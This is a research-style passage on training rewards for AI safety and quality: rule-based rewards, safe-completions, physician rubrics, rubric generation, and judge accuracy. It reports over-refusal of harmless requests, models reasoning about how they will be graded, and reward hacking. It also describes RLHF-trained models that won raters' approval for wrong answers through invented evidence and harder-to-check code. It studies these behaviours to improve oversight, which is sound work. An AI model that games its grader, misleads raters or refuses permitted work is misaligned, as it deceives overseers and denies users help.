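|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about one in seven harmless requests. In a published example, it declined to discuss the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Using rule-based rewards instead removed most of these refusals but allowed a few more unsafe answers.

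The paper's main measure is an F1 score combining the safety rate and the rate of answering harmless requests. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, the one trained on human labels 91.7 and the one trained only for helpfulness 95.8. Given the WildChat results, a score that ranks the helpfulness-only model above the one trained on human labels is a poor guide to safety. One reason is that about 80% of the prompts in the human evaluation were harmless, so even an unsafe model could give few unsafe answers.

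Whether rule-based rewards or human labels are better depends on how bad an unsafe answer is relative to a needless refusal. Compared with human labels, rule-based rewards led to about 12 fewer needless refusals per 100 harmless requests in the human evaluation, and about 4 more unsafe answers per 100 unsafe requests on WildChat. If both kinds of request were equally common, a developer who considered an unsafe answer more than about three times as bad as a needless refusal would prefer the human labels.

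Some of these measurements come from an automatic evaluation that used the same grader and propositions as the reward, and Mu and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce correlated errors. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta, flagged as unsafe 14.3% of the helpfulness-only model's WildChat answers, 4.8% of the rule-trained model's and 1.2% of the human-label model's. OpenAI's judge found more than twice as many unsafe answers from the helpfulness-only model, so the size of the improvement depends on the grader.

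The rule-based reward also partly made up for outdated safety data. OpenAI trained a smaller model using a reward model that had learned from this data, and the smaller model refused too often. Adding the rule-based reward to that reward model reduced needless refusals by about 10 percentage points and improved safety.

### How good the judge has to be

The largest judge's answers matched the researchers' labels 93.6% of the time, averaged over the propositions. Its accuracy was 99.6% at detecting threatening language but 82.9% at judging whether an answer was complete and accurate, which takes knowledge of the subject. The researchers had tuned the judge's instructions on answers from the same collection, so its accuracy on new answers could be lower.

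Results varied widely across four sizes of judge model. A ranking error occurs when a flawed answer gets a higher total reward than the ideal one.

| Judge | Mean accuracy | Ranking errors, brief refusals | Ranking errors, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The extra-small judge was less accurate than chance on the propositions, but its outputs still usually led to the right ranking when the model should refuse. This is possible because the reward uses the judge's probabilities. A judge that always answers "yes" can still assign "yes" a slightly higher probability when it is correct, and the fitted weights can use that difference.

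The small judges were less accurate on harmless requests, and this affected the models trained with them. Models trained with larger judges refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe. A developer who checked only for unsafe answers could therefore use a poor judge without noticing.

Accuracy figures can also mislead when a flaw is rare. On disallowed content, the extra-small judge was right 7.4% of the time and the small judge 92.5%. These figures add up to almost 100%, as they would if the extra-small judge flagged every answer and the small judge flagged none. The large judge's 96.9% is therefore only about four points better than never flagging anything. If it flagged as many answers as the researchers did, its kappa would be about 0.77.

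### From refusals to safe completions

Under the 2024 rules, the ideal brief refusal ended after saying that the model could not help. An answer that refused and then suggested a safe alternative ranked lower. A year later, OpenAI was training its models to offer such alternatives.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the change with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Training had taught o3 to base its response on the user's apparent intent, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

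OpenAI also rewrote its policy on criminal activity. Under the old version, the model had to refuse any request that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms but may not give usable instructions. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intent to cause harm. Many labels collected under the old policy would be wrong under the new one.

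Safe-completions training uses two reward models. One scores safety from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for full compliance, with intermediate values for minor or borderline violations. The other scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and gives credit either for doing what the user asked or for offering a clear explanation and useful alternatives. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

A seriously unsafe answer gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is, which a weighted sum can't guarantee. A bare refusal also gets a low reward. In an invented example, a refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 and a safety score of 1 gets a reward of 0.1, while one that adds good alternatives might get 0.6.

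A borderline answer can still earn more than a fully compliant one. For example, an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.63, while the fully compliant answer earned 0.6. How much training favours borderline answers therefore depends on how severely the safety model scores minor violations.

### What the new reward changed

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In a controlled experiment, they compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completions made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety stayed about the same overall on harmless and malicious requests, but fell slightly on malicious requests about crime. Yuan and colleagues think this drop came mostly from less serious failures.

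For safe answers to malicious requests, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of this rise is due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and gives higher scores to answers that add safety advice or alternatives, as the model was trained to do.

OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained with safe-completions. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer on ambiguous requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but it was also more capable and differed in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The judge that rated severity was not given OpenAI's content policy.

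As another check, three to five reviewers from outside the project compared answers to each of 2,000 prompts, using their own judgement of safety instead of OpenAI's policy. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completions model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completions model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. These comparisons are better evidence of helpfulness than the helpfulness scale, because the reviewers did not have to treat a refusal as worthless.

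### Safety scores in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests of the model, uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure for difficult conversations. This measure requires only that the model's answer and actions be allowed, so a bare refusal would pass. OpenAI measures needless refusals separately and reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer judgmental caveats than its predecessors.

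Other developers also report the two kinds of error separately. In July 2026, Anthropic gave rates of harmless responses and over-refusal for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* covers safety, tone and unjustified refusals in its automated evaluations. These figures describe the models' behavior, and readers can't infer from them how accurate the graders used in training were.

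In its card for Astra, OpenAI lists better grading during reinforcement learning among the model's alignment improvements but gives no error rate. OpenAI also reports that the model sometimes reasons about how it will be graded, and that this became slightly more common during training, though the increase varied between datasets. A model that reasons about its grader may learn to satisfy the wording of a rule without serving its purpose.

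OpenAI warns in the same card that policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. It had given the same warning in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6. A policy change can therefore make old test results outdated, as well as old labels.

### Quick to change, but limited to what somebody wrote

With rule-based rewards, a developer can edit a rule, check the judge on a few hundred answers and refit the weights the same day, but the model must be retrained before its behaviour changes. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rarely refused harmless requests but had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic addressed most of the problem by changing the instructions its chatbot receives with every conversation, and left fixing it in training to future models.

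An explicit rule can also fix one mistake but cause another. OpenAI's rules for self-harm conversations give higher scores to answers without links or other resources. This stops the model from giving everyone a US hotline number, but it also lowers the score of an answer that gives the right number for the user's country. Unlike a rubric written for a single prompt, the rule applies to every request of that type.

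Even if the judge applies its rules perfectly, it can push the model in the wrong direction when a request is sorted into the wrong group. Mu and colleagues used automatic labels to decide which rules applied. Human labelers agreed with only 85% of the automatic "harmless" labels. For the other 15%, the reward encouraged a full answer to a request that people thought called for some kind of refusal. This may explain part of the gap in safety between rule-based rewards and human labels.

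The safety rules do not cover some dangerous answers. A request for help with mouldy bathroom tiles is harmless, so the judge would check whether the answer was helpful and complete. Advice to mix bleach and vinegar could pass, because accidental poisoning is outside the example policy's four areas and the judge might rate the answer accurate if it missed the danger. OpenAI describes the policy as deliberately incomplete. A rule about household chemicals would be easy to add, but someone would first have to think of it.

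The people who write the rules are poorly placed to find such omissions. Researchers on the OpenAI project labelled the answers used to tune the judge and also carried out the human evaluation. Their agreement with the judge shows that it follows the policy as they understand it. Mu and colleagues warn that replacing human feedback with a model's also reduces supervision and could magnify the model's biases, and they suggest combining human and model feedback.

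Outside testers can find gaps that a developer's own checks missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening when OpenAI's separate safety classifiers were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

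## Expert checklists as rewards, from HealthBench to reinforcement learning

A rubric written for a single prompt can be more specific than OpenAI's safety rules. A chemist's rubric for the question about mouldy bathroom tiles could take ten points off any answer that recommends mixing bleach with vinegar. OpenAI had physicians write such criteria for HealthBench, its 2025 medical benchmark, and other researchers soon began using similar checklists as rewards.

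### Physicians' criteria and a judge's verdicts

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. *Dissecting HealthBench* counts 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for faults such as dangerous advice. A judge model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, marks whether the answer meets each criterion.

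Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark on a UK government site, gives an example rubric. A woman with type 2 diabetes is afraid of needles and asks what she should know about insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for advising her to consult a professional about the dose. It loses 8 points for making up clinical information and 2 for being too technical. An answer that does everything right gets 22 out of 22, and the same answer with one invented fact gets 14 out of 22, or 0.64.

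About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions. This emphasis on completeness may help explain why physicians answering without AI scored only 0.13 on the benchmark, since a short, correct reply can still miss most of the points. Physicians working with OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone.

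### How closely the judge agrees with physicians

OpenAI tested the judge on 34 shared criteria, covering subjects such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context. Between two and five physicians gave verdicts on each of 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 score of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%.

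A label's F1 score combines how often a judge is right when it uses that label and what share of the true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts equally. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44.

The physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of cases. Chance agreement at these rates would be about 65%, so kappa is roughly 0.37, which is low for experts applying a written criterion. The same figures imply that one physician's verdicts would have a macro F1 of about 0.68 against another's. *MeditronFO* (2026) calculated 0.672 for physicians from the same data, and 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, an open model. A judge can score higher than the physicians on this measure without knowing more medicine if it predicts the verdict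 most physicians would give in each case, because every physician sometimes departs from that verdict.

Differences in how strict physicians were explain little of the disagreement. A physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good answers and split on borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written conversations would therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because these problems explain about 3% of the variation.

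Agreement can be much higher on other material. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two board-certified physicians graded 197 HealthBench items and agreed with a kappa of 0.897. A third physician resolved their disagreements, and the GPT-4.1 judge matched the final verdict on 189 of the 197 items.

OpenAI's test leaves out the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. On these criteria, *MeditronFO* found Gemma-4-31B more lenient than GPT-4.1, and the gap varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction could remove it. A developer therefore can't safely compare HealthBench scores from different judges. Inspect Evals, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.22, compared with the 0.16 OpenAI reported. o3 scored 0.505 on a sample of 250 conversations, compared with the 0.60 OpenAI reported for the full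 set.

### Two formulas for the same verdicts

HealthBench divides the points an answer earns by the most it could earn:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / sum of positive points

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward that also gives credit for the faults an answer avoids:

reward = (points for merits present + points for faults avoided) / (sum of all points, ignoring minus signs)

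The table applies both formulas to a rubric with two merits, worth +5 and +3, and one fault, worth −4.

| Answer | HealthBench score | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both merits, no fault | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First merit only | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| First merit and the fault | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| Nothing relevant | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| The fault only | −0.50 | 0.00 |

An answer with the first merit and the fault scores (5 − 4)/8 under HealthBench's rule and 5/12 under the normalised one. An answer with no relevant content scores a third under the normalised rule just by avoiding the fault.

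For this rubric, the normalised reward always equals (8 × HealthBench score + 4)/12, so the two formulas rank answers to the same prompt identically. They differ only in scale and offset, which GRPO removes by standardising rewards within each group. A policy would therefore get the same training signal from either formula.

The formula does matter when a developer reads the score as a measure of quality or averages it over prompts, because a rubric that lists many faults gives a weak answer a high normalised reward. It also matters when a second reward depends on the first. For example, Baichuan's factuality penalty takes effect as the rubric score rises above about 0.75, and which answers reach that level would depend on the formula. The two formulas are equivalent in the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, because every criterion had a positive weight.

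Clipping scores to between 0 and 1 can also change the training signal. Inspect Evals and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) let single answers score below zero and clip only the final average. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips every answer's score instead. With two answers scoring 0.5 and −0.5, the first method gives an average of 0 and the second 0.25. If a developer used the second method for rewards, an answer containing only a fault would earn 0, the same as an answer with nothing relevant in it, so training would not favor the harmless one.

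### A harder version and a test with planted errors

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' consultations, documentation and research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 out of 100, and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. The new version adjusts each score for the answer's length (*InclusionMed*, 2026), which makes it harder to earn points by mentioning everything.

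OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a separate panel of physicians compared answers directly and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by physicians. The company also describes turning physicians' feedback into new rubrics and evaluation criteria. By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers.

A high rubric score shows that an answer meets the listed criteria, but the answer may still have faults the rubric doesn't cover. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions, then had another model add a single medical error to each answer, changing nothing else. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample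 of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In about 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

Most often, the flawed answer got the same score as the original. Counting a tie as half a win, the original won 59.9% of comparisons on HealthBench, where chance is 50%. This means the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the flawed answer did. Results on HealthBench Professional were close to chance, probably in part because its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in the HealthBench sample.

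The rubrics were especially bad at detecting some kinds of error that the reviewers unanimously agreed mattered, including wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored the same as the safe answer. A physician writing criteria in advance can require the right drug but can't list every wrong number a model might produce. Changing the judge did not solve the problem, since ties were also the most common result with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 as judges.

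Claim-by-claim checking caught many of the errors the rubrics missed. Farrow and colleagues ran a simplified version of SAFE on 380 tied pairs. It extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of them and found 87.5% of those claims unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct.

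Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes models make on their own. The experiment shows that HealthBench's criteria can miss serious errors, but not how often such errors occur in practice.

### From a reference answer to a reward

Physicians' time is expensive, and HealthBench's rubrics cover only 5,000 conversations. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The models received each question with a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's knowledge. They had to write 7 to 20 criteria per question and label each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

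One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose) but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. The generator wrote seven criteria from this answer. The two essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending the 150-milliequivalent dose. Three important criteria cover the reason for a partial correction, the calculation steps and the patient's data. An optional criterion covers interpreting the blood test, and the pitfall is failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

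Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning such a list into a reward. In the explicit method, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a fixed formula adds them up:

reward = weights of criteria met / sum of all weights

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data but recommends giving all 780 at once would score at least 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32. An answer that correctly recommends 150 and says nothing else would score 1.0 out of 5.3, or 0.19.

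In the implicit method, the judge reads the whole rubric along with the answer and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The judge can treat a wrong dose as decisive, but nothing forces it to. With 16 answers per prompt and 7.5 criteria per rubric, this method needs 16 verdicts, compared with about 120 for the explicit method. However, a single rating doesn't show which criterion an answer failed.

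The wording of pitfalls is a weak point of the explicit method. All weights are positive, so a pitfall has to describe good behaviour, such as "The response avoids misinformation". But the published instructions call for pitfalls that begin with phrases such as "Does not mention" and have negative weights, and the bicarbonate rubric uses that wording. If a pitfall were given to the judge in that form with a weight of +0.9, the formula would reward the omission it was supposed to penalise.

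### How much the rubric adds

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The implicit method gave the best results overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than rubrics for individual questions.

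The comparison with an unaided judge combines two advantages, because the generator had also seen a reference answer. Another experiment helps separate the two. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. In every case the judge gave a single rating.

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
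| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than judging against a reference answer, but the gap in the table is only 0.3 points. Inspect Evals reports standard errors of about 1.9 points on 250 HealthBench conversations, which implies roughly 1 point on 1,000 conversations, so this gap could easily be chance. Generated rubrics beat the physicians' own by 1.1 points, which is also too little to show that the model wrote better rubrics.

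GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing on HealthBench, so any bias in its grading could have raised both the training and test scores. That bias can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, where answers are graded against a fixed answer key.

Changing the details of the rubric had only a modest effect on the score. A model scored 37.2% with all criteria included and 34.9% with only the essential ones. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, and removing the labels that marked importance raised the score to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write pitfall criteria poorly because doing so requires anticipating how another model will fail. Confusion over the wording may also have contributed.

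### What a rubric does for a small judge

A small model may not know enough medicine to grade an answer without a rubric, but it can check whether the answer recommends 150 milliequivalents. To test how much rubrics help, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four judges, with and without rubrics.

| Judge | Policy's score, with rubric | Policy's score, without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
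| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The smallest judge gained the most from a rubric, and with one it trained a better policy than any of the larger judges did without one. The 14B judge hardly gained at all, so the benefit does not consistently grow as the judge gets smaller. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of the pattern.

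A larger test by Gunjal and colleagues supports the general finding. They took 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had o3 write a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning or adding outdated information. With rubrics, judges of every size more often gave the approved answer the higher score, and small judges improved most.

Farrow and colleagues saw a similar effect with 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers. The judge's strength made a large difference with generic rubrics and a smaller one with rubrics that listed particular facts. They then deleted the criteria that checked facts from the most specific rubrics. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer's win rate, again counting ties as half a win, fell from 79% to 66%, and ties rose from under 4% to 39%. The remaining criteria, such as relevance and completeness, often could not separate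 a true answer from a false one.

### Whether models write the criteria that experts would

*Rubrics as Rewards* suggests that generated rubrics can train a small model about as well as physicians' rubrics. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test and reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

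Ordinary judges chose the better answer in only 40% to 47% of pairs, which is below chance, because the pairs were picked to mislead them. Systems that wrote their own rubrics before judging reached about 58%. The accuracy gap between using these rubrics and using the human ones was 27%, and giving the models more computation for rubric writing barely narrowed it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to requirements that the instruction implies but does not state. For instance, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest stops even if nobody asks for them.

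The two results are compatible because the generator in *Rubrics as Rewards* had a reference answer containing much of what an expert would look for, while RubricBench gave its models only the instruction. A reference answer can therefore substitute well for an expert only if someone first writes a good one.

Generated rubrics can also cover the right topic but omit the specific fact an answer should contain. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares generated rubrics for financial research with experts' rubrics on three benchmarks. Its method reproduced 41%, 61% and 81% of the experts' criteria along with the expected value, such as a particular figure. The best rival method reproduced between 32% and 46%. When the comparison ignored the values, two rivals covered more of the experts' criteria than FinAutoRubric on every benchmark, but one of those two ranked answers least like the experts of all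 the methods.

Some systems give the generator better source material. Farrow and colleagues describe two of them, OpenRubrics and RubricHub. OpenRubrics derives criteria by comparing different answers to a question, while RubricHub uses reference answers and produces much more specific criteria. Training with either one improved models' HealthBench scores.

Other researchers train the generator, rewarding it when its rubrics help pick the better of two answers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) does this with a system called ReVeR and compares its rubrics with the experts' rubrics in RubricBench. ReVeR's rubrics were closest to the experts' before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, agreement fell on every measure, although ReVeR's criteria still matched the experts' more precisely than those of Rubric-ARM, another trained generator.

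The reason is that the generator received no reward when two answers tied, and strict yes-or-no rules often produce ties. It therefore wrote more general principles that the judge could grade by degree, and these matched the experts' criteria less often. Such principles may capture real differences in quality that the experts left out, but they also bring back some of the vagueness that a checklist is supposed to remove.

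Generated criteria can make a judge worse. On three general benchmarks in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a plain judge averaged 87.0, while a judge using self-written rubrics averaged 78.5 and Rubric-ARM averaged 68.1. The paper's own method, which learns its rubrics, reached 87.2, and a conventional reward model reached 90.3. The learned rubrics were clearly better at checking precise instructions, scoring 81.9 against the conventional model's 64.1. An overall impression already works well for judging broad preferences, and a poor checklist can distract the judge from it.

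Even a rubric that an expert would approve may become outdated as the policy changes. Mahmoud and colleagues point to research on collecting new criteria during training, because a list written beforehand can miss faults that appear only once the policy has learned to satisfy it.

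## An experiment on human raters approving wrong answers

Developers often test judges and reward models by comparing them with human grades, which assumes people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make this harder in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They had people grade small models' answers before and after RLHF. People approved more answers after training, although accuracy barely improved. A later study found serious faults in the training setup, so the size of the effect is doubtful.

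### Two tasks with known answers

In the reading task, a model gets a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers and argues for it. The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset for which three to five people with no time limit settled the correct answers. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a set of coding challenges. A program is correct only if it passes all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

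Evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten to judge each program. Those judging reading answers could consult the passage, but at 240 words a minute they would have had time to read only about 720 words, roughly a fifth of it. The programming evaluators could run the code and write their own tests.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to evaluate reading answers and 20 to evaluate programming answers, then dropped those who did poorly or cheated in a trial phase. The 35 remaining reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 remaining programming evaluators were mainly engineering and computer science students.

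A correct decision on a reading answer paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. Pay for judging programs also depended on stated confidence. A correct verdict paid $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, a wrong one paid $1 and $2, and "unsure" paid $2. An evaluator who has a probability p of being right therefore expects

pay at 100% confidence = 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

pay at 75% confidence = 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

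The first is higher whenever p is above 1/6, so claiming full confidence is always the best choice for anyone who does at least as well as guessing. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability.

### What the models were rewarded for

The team trained Llama 2 7B on the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder 7B on the programming task, both with PPO. For reading, it compared two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in the same kind of task. The other had learned from 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers.

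For programming, the team designed the reward to imitate a hurried evaluator. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and evaluators' verdicts.

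The table compares evaluations of 250 questions per task. The last column gives the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved. This rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
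| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance after the model was trained. They had not reduced their effort, since those on the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after training, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most evaluators made more errors after training, although the evidence for programming is weaker because only ten people took part in that task.

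When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose and the false-positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. For example, it would start defending one answer and end up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were harder to spot. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more plausible. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

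The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which were often simple, like those in the reward. One wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure let evaluators find the mistake.

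### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the published code cut each reading passage to about 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model's input did not include the passage. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

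They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the passage for the policy and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore depended on access to the passage.

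Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team considers the limited information a deliberate part of the design, since real raters can't check long documents either. That is a reasonable defence of limiting the reward model, but not of limiting the policy, because a model that answers questions about a document would normally have the document. The original paper also presented its setup as standard RLHF and did not mention the shortened passages.

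Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so they can't say whether people would have approved more of the remaining wrong answers. They also did not retrain the programming model. That model's setup was less badly affected, but it cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and its 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code.

The original experiment is still evidence that people under a short time limit can approve more wrong answers when training rewards plausibility and gives little incentive for accuracy. It is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. It also used old 7-billion-parameter models. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but people might find the remaining ones harder to spot.

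### Confident wording and missed errors

Wording alone can affect how many errors raters notice. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, and paid raters to check the answers for factual errors. They also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

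| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by raters | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters flagged the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The gap between raters and researchers was 22 percentage points for authoritative answers and 5 for cautious ones. The sample had only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the smaller difference between authoritative and ordinary answers could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

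Raters were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia but probably did little checking. They received £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. A typical pair therefore took less than three minutes, and in that time the rater had to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

A separate group of raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and their scores had a 0.68 correlation with how assertive the answers seemed. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that raters rewarded the tone. In an earlier part of the study, a factual error lowered the quality score much less than a refusal did. A reward model trained on such scores could easily learn to favour confidence over accuracy.

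### Conditions in commercial rating work

Commercial raters may also have little time or lack relevant knowledge. Most reporting on this concerns GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate answers from Google's Gemini models, so it may not describe the whole industry.

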